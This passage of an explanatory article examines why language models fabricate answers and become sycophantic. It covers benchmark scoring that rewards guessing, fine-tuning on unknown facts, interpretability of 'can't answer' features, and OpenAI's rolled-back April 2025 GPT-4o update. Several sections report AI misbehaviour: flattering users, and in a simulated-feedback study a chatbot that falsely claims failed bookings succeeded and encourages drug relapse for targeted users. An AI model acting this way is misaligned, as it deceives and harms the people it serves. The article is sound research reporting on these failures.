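If later training can reduce fabrications, something else must explain why they persist. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess never scores worse than declining to answer, however unlikely it is to be right. A model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays, with a 1-in-365 chance of getting each one right, would on average earn about three points and produce about 997 false dates, while a model that declined every time would score zero.

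Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, taken from two well-known leaderboards along with SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but a reply that does not help the user earns three or four points, while a fair reply with factual errors can earn five or six. Language models also grade some of the other tests, and such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

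OpenAI's post illustrates the problem by comparing two small models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, the company's own test of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wizwand's leaderboard page, *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, gives the same figures for the two small models and adds larger ones, two of which appear below. For the larger models, the share declined is what remains after subtracting the correct and incorrect shares.

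| Model, without web search | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |

On accuracy, o4-mini scored two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many false answers. For a user who can't check the answers, gpt-5-thinking-mini is much safer.

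However, OpenAI chose to compare two models that differ strikingly. The larger gpt-5-thinking did only slightly better than its predecessor, o3. gpt-5-thinking declined about one in nine of the questions it didn't answer correctly and answered the rest wrongly. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini declined two-thirds of such questions.

### How much the scoring explains

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises the score on a right-or-wrong test. They do not show by experiment that such tests make developers' models fabricate more, or that changing the scoring would make the models fabricate less. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark affects a model only if the developer trains on similar scores or uses the results to choose between versions of the model.

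The explanation only partly fits the first ChatGPT. Its training reward was based on people's rankings of answers rather than on benchmark scores, and the rankers' preference for answers that looked comprehensive would have encouraged guessing even without benchmarks. OpenAI may also have used benchmark results to choose which version to release, but that would have influenced the model less directly.

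The case is stronger for models trained on right-or-wrong scores. Cole (2026) notes in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* that when language models judge answers during training, developers often reduce the judgement to pass or fail. If "I don't know" and a confident false date both fail, training favours guessing over the honest answer, because a guess is occasionally right.

The SimpleQA results also suggest that benchmarks are not the whole explanation. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to decline about half of the questions even though the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. That scoring discourages developers from reducing guessing, but they can still do it if they accept a slightly lower accuracy score.

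### Scoring in late 2026

Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to change, for example by stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. They argue that separate tests for hallucination have little influence while the best-known rankings reward guessing. Kalai repeated the argument in a lecture at MIT in March 2026. In their notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) list incentives in evaluation as the reason hallucinations persist.

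Some tests report more than accuracy. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark in use in 2026, gives a hallucination rate alongside its accuracy score, according to figures reproduced by the website Live in the Future. Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error, based on the confidence that models state in their answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure fabrication. A model that got every answer wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

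Right-or-wrong scoring remained common in autumn 2026. In September, Cole described pass-or-fail judgements as frequent in training. In October, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of research on models that write out their reasoning, listed scoring by outcome alone as one of three recurring weaknesses in benchmarks. Its criticism is broader than Kalai and colleagues', because a single score also hides whether a correct answer rested on unsupported reasoning. Neither paper counted how many benchmarks had changed their rules since 2025.

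## Unknown names: how a model trained to answer fails to say "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline questions, but the people who write the example answers do not know what the model learned in pretraining. OpenAI gave this as one reason for ChatGPT's made-up answers.

Suppose a trainer who has read a history of Westerbrook writes that its library opened in 1921. The answer is true, but after pretraining, the model gave 1921 a probability of only 10%. Training on this example raises that probability and also teaches the model to answer questions about obscure libraries with a definite year. The model may then give a year for the next town's library, about which it has learned nothing. Conversely, a trainer who writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered teaches the model to withhold what it has learned.

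### How imitation hides missing knowledge

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, described the problem a year before ChatGPT came out. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate examples of what people did, as in fine-tuning on written answers. People act on information that the model may lack. Someone who already has a piece of information rarely asks for it, so a model that imitates this person will rarely ask either, and has to fill the gap with a guess. Gao expressed this as a formula:

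P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h), summed over all possible h

Here x is the reply and h is the missing information. Generating a reply is equivalent to drawing h from the model's probabilities, then writing what a person who had seen that value would write. In the Westerbrook case, h is the year. Half the time the model draws 1908 and continues as confidently as someone who had looked it up, which is why Gao wrote that the method "fails silently".

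A model that knows more than the person it imitates has the reverse problem, because it learns to perform only as well as that person. Gao considered this less dangerous, though it can hide a model's abilities. The mismatch also applies to skills. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its trainers will use a calculator as rarely as they do and get more sums wrong.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, made a similar argument in a talk at Berkeley in 2023. According to The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to read answers from it. If an example gives the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains it, the model learns to read out a fact, but if the example gives the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph lacks it, the model learns to answer even when it lacks the fact. Schulman predicted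 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would make up more, because those answers contain facts that the small models lack.

His remedy was to include training examples that express doubt or reject a false premise, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to respond that way. Gao also expected reinforcement learning to help, since too much or too little confidence lowers the reward, but only if the reward measures the right thing. Schulman conceded that OpenAI's reward did this poorly, because its reward model didn't usefully measure how much more accurate the better of two answers was.

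### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To find out which facts the model had learned, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions and answers. For each set, they collected the answer made of the most likely tokens and 16 randomly sampled answers, giving 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

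| Group | Likeliest answer | Random answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

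The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on new questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that stage, removing the unknown examples from the training set barely changed the results. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and it made more errors on the new questions when its training set had contained more unknown facts.

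A simple equation described most of the variation in accuracy on the test questions:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

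Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. Accuracy on the highly known questions, which the model used to get right every time, fell from 95.6% early in training to 55.8% at the end. The harm also spread to different kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could lead to errors about who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The figures below, calculated from their results, are for training stopped at its best point.

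| Answers to unknown training questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model lost about one correct answer for every five wrong answers it avoided. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta used a related method for its Llama 3 models, matching the fine-tuning examples to what the models had learned in pretraining.

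### A habit of answering or a kind of forgetting

The experiment used one model and short questions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the Qwen model they report in most detail, accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy did not fall.

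But Gekhman's and Kaplan's main tests counted errors on facts the models had known before fine-tuning, while Schulman's argument was about questions a model cannot answer. If fine-tuning teaches a general habit of answering, unknown facts should do similar damage whatever they are about. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. The model learned all of them. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million places with realistic names, but never by more than four points after training on codes.

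Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones whose names have similar internal representations. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model became more likely to place Milan there too. They give an approximate rule:

chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η√(Mρ²/d)))

The function g decreases as the value in brackets grows.

- m is the model's original lead for the right answer over its nearest rival.
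- η is the learning rate, the size of each training step.
- M is the number of new facts.
- ρ² is the average squared similarity between the new names and the old one.
- d is the number of dimensions in which the model represents a name.

A hundred times as many new facts would therefore cause ten times the disturbance, and making the names half as similar would halve it. The rule predicts which facts are more at risk, but not how many a model will lose. It does fit the results of a further test with 10,000 invented places, in which the researchers replaced parts of realistic names with pieces of code. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points with fully realistic names, by 7.2 and 3.8 with mixed names, and by 2.1 with pure codes.

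In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on people who weren't in the earlier training. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute, such as university subject, was about a new person, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people covered in the earlier training. The model had developed something like a habit of paying less attention to the person's name and relying more on the rest of the question. Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to produce the next one. Adding a few known facts at the end of training largely repaired the damage.

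These findings are compatible, since a model that relies less on the name will produce an answer that fits the form of the question. But neither experiment was designed to show whether fine-tuning makes a model less likely to say "I don't know".

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, came closer by using ordinary training answers written by volunteers. They split each answer into separate claims and asked the base model five questions about each factual claim, twice each. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it. For Qwen 3 4B, about a fifth of the factual claims failed this test. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers without those claims, trained Qwen on the result and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The table shows how many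 claims each person's Wikipedia article supported and how many it did not. The unsupported counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Fine-tuning answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Written by the base model | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
| Written by people, unknown claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

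Removing unknown claims cut unsupported claims by more than three-quarters, but it also halved the supported ones. Most of the effect came from the model declining to write some biographies, almost all of them about people for whom the ordinary version had made things up. In the biographies the model still wrote, supported claims stayed at about ten per person, while unsupported ones fell from 18 to eight.

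Training on the base model's own answers did not help, though it might seem the simplest way to keep a model to what it knows. The base model also makes things up, and fine-tuning on its answers repeats those errors.

The experiment does not fully isolate the cause. The rewriting model could replace an answer with a refusal when too little of the answer remained, so Qwen may have learned to decline partly from examples of declining. In a separate test, Becker and colleagues changed only the share of known claims in the data and again found that unknown claims led to more fabrication.

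### Familiar and unfamiliar names inside a model

Schulman said in his talk that models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. If so, a model's internal activity should differ between names it has learned about and names it has not. Anthropic's researchers looked for this difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published their results in March 2025. They used a second network to break the model's activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, and traced how these features strengthened or suppressed one another.

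Researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When Claude was given a sentence about Batkin to continue, outside a chat, it wrote that he played pickleball. In a chat, it apologised and said it had no record of him.

The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appeared to be active by default in any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. Michael Jordan's name activated features for familiar names, which suppressed the group, so the model replied "basketball". On this account, fine-tuning had made declining to answer the model's default.

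To test the explanation, the researchers changed the features' strength. When they strengthened the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies that suggested doubt. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers believe they found only part of the mechanism.

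The same mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, evidently enough to remove the default refusal, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline that question too. This might also help explain GPT-3.5-era errors about well-known people, but the experiment covered a few chosen prompts in a newer model, and ChatGPT may not have had the same mechanism.

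Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature in the smaller Gemma became active for real names such as *12 Angry Men*, and another for altered ones such as *20 Angry Men*.

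They then tested the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature's influence greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so fine-tuning probably used a distinction already learned in pretraining. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

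Ferrando and colleagues also found that some of the components that retrieve facts attended less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names. Fine-tuning on unseen people had a similar effect in Dang's experiment.

A model may have learned false information about a familiar name. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in Arabic the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the model's entity recognition features still affected its answers, even though the association was false.

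### How well internal signals predict errors

These experiments support a limited version of the claim that a model "knows that it does not know". Its internal activity distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names, and the difference affects whether it answers. But the model may not be able to report that difference. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

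The signals are also less reliable as predictors of individual errors. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that an earlier 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma had answered, and found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.73), compared with 50% by chance. A chatbot that used this feature to decide when to decline would still give many false answers or withhold many correct ones.

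In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten chat models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on answerable questions and on questions that either have no definite answer or can't be answered from a supplied text. For each question, they compared the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of a reply such as "I don't know". In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B scored the answering token 3.25 points higher on an unanswerable question, which makes that token about 26 times as probable as the declining one.

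This difference ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 81% of the time on average, ranging from 64% to 91% across models and tests. The models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The rate was 11% for the best model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and 41% for the worst, Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues then traced the choice to about 5% of each model's components. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the choice. The researchers also multiplied each group's output by up to three.

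| Change | Answered unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthen components that favour declining | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Strengthen components that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening either group therefore reduced one kind of error but increased the other, much as OpenAI had found when it trained ChatGPT to be more cautious. Even when the researchers multiplied the output of the group linked to declining to answer by 1,000, the models answered some unanswerable questions.

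A small separate classifier that used the output of the same components correctly judged whether a question was answerable 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own first-token preference. It also cut wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier that used randomly chosen components got only 69% right, so the selected components contained information that the models did not fully use. But the first classifier learned from questions that people had already labelled as answerable or not, and its advantage fell to about seven points on new sets of questions.

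The order of events differs from Anthropic's account, in which declining came first and a familiar name suppressed it. One possible reason is that developers fine-tune their models differently. The questions also differed. An unfamiliar name can be a sign to a model that it lacks information, but a text that omits one necessary fact may contain only familiar names.

Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, so their results do not cover questions about Adam Kalai's birthday or the year the Westerbrook library opened. When they repeated the classifier test on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, accuracy on new sets of questions improved by about six points.

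## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

ChatGPT's parameters stay fixed until OpenAI trains and releases a new version, so marking an answer with a thumbs-down doesn't change the running model. The next person who asks the same question gets an answer drawn from the same probabilities.

Users' ratings can affect later versions of a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on these ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear rather than what was accurate.

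### What a developer can do with a rating

Developers can treat ratings as error reports and read the marked answers to find faults. They can also train a reward model on ratings instead of rankings. Or they can use the rating itself as the reward and train the chatbot directly on the rated answers, making those with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. Finally, they can run an A/B test, giving a new version to a small share of users before launch and comparing its ratings with the current version's.

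OpenAI's help page for the 2022 ChatGPT asked users to mark incorrect answers, so the documented use of the ratings was to report errors. The launch version could not have been trained on its own users' ratings, because it had no users before then. OpenAI had trained its reward model on paid trainers' rankings instead. It is unclear whether OpenAI trained later GPT-3.5 versions on users' ratings.

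By 2025, OpenAI used user ratings in both training and launch tests, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI described a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but did not explain how it turned ratings of old answers into scores for new ones. During reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers that no user has rated, so OpenAI probably trained a second model to predict the ratings.

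### How preferences become a reward

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers usually fit the scores to comparisons, in which a rater has seen two answers to the same prompt and preferred one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the standard method. It treats the probability that a rater prefers one answer as σ(the difference between the two scores), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The loss for each comparison is

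loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. If the two scores are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's score is higher by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is lower by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores of winning answers up and those of losing answers down.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating does not fit this formula, because the user has rated only one answer and there is no y_l to compare it with. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad.

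Once the rewards exist, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to maximise

average reward − (1/β) · KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the earlier model's, and the formula penalises that movement. A larger β weakens the penalty and gives the reward more influence. At the exact maximum, which real training only approximates, each answer's new probability is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by e^(β·r). If the rewards of two answers differ by d, the odds of the higher-reward answer against the other are e^(β·d) times what they were before.

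### An example with two rewards

Developers can also add several rewards together, each with a weight. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes extra reward signals for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With a main reward and a reward based on user ratings, the total is

R = (1 − w) · r_main + w · r_user

where w is the weight of the user ratings.

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that the Westerbrook library surely opened in 1908 and asks it to confirm the date. The model could honestly say that it can't, or it could falsely agree. The honest answer gets 0.6 from the main reward and 0.3 from the user-rating reward, while the agreeable answer gets 0.4 and 0.8. If the user-rating reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer totals 0.6 − 0.3w and the agreeable one totals 0.4 + 0.4w. The agreeable answer therefore scores higher when w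 is above 2/7, or about 29%.

The last column of the table shows the effect of training, assuming that these are the only two possible answers, that the earlier model gave the agreeable one 20% of the time, and that β is 10.

| Weight of user ratings | Reward for honest answer | Reward for agreeable answer | Agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 12% |
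| 29% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 53% |

When user ratings have a weight above 29%, training makes false confirmations more common than they were in the earlier model. Lower weights also do harm. At 20%, honest answers still earn more total reward, but the trained model confirms the false date almost four times as often as it would without user ratings, because the ratings dilute the reward that was correcting the fault.

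### The release and the rollback

OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update. The company had already released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to change its personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

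The combined model also scored generally well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company gave the users' positive reaction more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

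The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much people used the model. If training on these ratings makes a model more flattering because users reward flattery, a test based on the same ratings will tend to show an improvement.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

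According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI did not report whether the update led the model to give more false dates or invent more sources, so the incident is only indirect evidence about fabrication.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It was more cautious about the cause in its longer post of 2 May, which gave an "early assessment" that the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not give the reward weights or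 results from training without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even without exact measurements. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. In its earlier post, OpenAI had also said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

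### Whether people reward agreement

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people rate agreeable answers too highly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this on existing data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used the features to predict which answer people had preferred, and were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

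Sharma and colleagues also wrote messages in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and used a language model to produce convincing replies that agreed with the user. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

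The researchers then showed people the false replies alongside the corrections with explanations, without letting them look anything up. People usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These people had not written the messages and had no mistaken belief to defend, so the experiment may understate the problem with users' ratings.

A later study from Meta found a weaker preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human judgements, including HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used.

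| Dataset | People who judged | Winner more agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because a good answer agrees with a correct claim. But the last column covers moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, so agreeing with them is a fault. Chatbot Arena, whose votes come from real users and so most resemble ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement on these claims.

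Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who holds a misconception may favour an answer that repeats it because it seems true, while an independent rater is less likely to share the misconception. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, so if they are right, these ratings are a poor source of reward. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but the votes on moral claims in Chatbot Arena are consistent with it.

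### How training amplifies a small bias

Raters' bias affects the model only if the reward model learns it. Shapira and colleagues show that this depends on how raters choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the average is positive and the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones.

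Because the learned reward depends on the average log-odds, a few strong rejections of agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer agreement in each of nine pairs, but only 1% do in a tenth, where the false answer is dangerous. Agreement wins nine of the ten pairs, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. This effect depends on some raters recognising the danger.

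For light training, where β is small, the effect on the chatbot is approximately

change in agreement ≈ β · Cov(agreement, reward)

The covariance is positive when the earlier model's agreeing answers tend to have higher rewards than its corrections. With only two possible answers, it equals p(1 − p)d, where p is the earlier model's probability of agreeing and d is the agreeing answer's reward minus the correction's. In the Westerbrook example with a 40% weight on user ratings, p is 0.2 and d is 0.08. At β = 1, the formula predicts a rise of 1.28 percentage points, close to the exact 1.31. If the earlier model almost never agreed with the false date, p(1 − p) would be close to zero and training would have little agreement to amplify.

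Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on these questions and fell on the others.

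Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing agreement. In the Westerbrook example at a 40% weight, subtracting 0.08 from the agreeable answer's reward would keep its probability at 20%. To apply the penalty, a developer would need software that reliably detects agreement with a false belief. They did not train a model with the penalty.

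### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested the effect of training a chatbot only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model, which already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users and give the ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the rated answers and then collected new ones.

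In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking software returned an error that the users could not see. They tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which earned good ratings because users would discover the lie only after rating the answer. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

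In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

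Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

The experiment had no real users, and its designers chose situations where they expected problems. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also just one of several signals OpenAI used. The results show that training on such ratings can teach a model to deceive when nothing else in the reward counteracts it, but not how often this happens in a commercial product.

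### Earlier stages of training

If sycophancy came mainly from human preferences, it would be weak before preference training and strong afterwards. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Their three tests measured how often a model dropped a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or protected a user's self-image when giving advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

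| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Shares opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
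| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the average increase was 0.3 points. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterward. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of fine-tuning examples matters more than people's preferences. They estimate that fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training for the three models.

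One weakness is that language models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so a human bias towards agreement could have entered during fine-tuning through another company's chatbot. Another is that the three models are small.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In the first kind of test, they placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Every base model already moved towards the named answer, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Ten comparisons of this kind, repeated across models and datasets, gave 200 cases, and base models and their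 released descendants ranked the claims in the same order in 196 of them. This deference therefore seems to come from pretraining.

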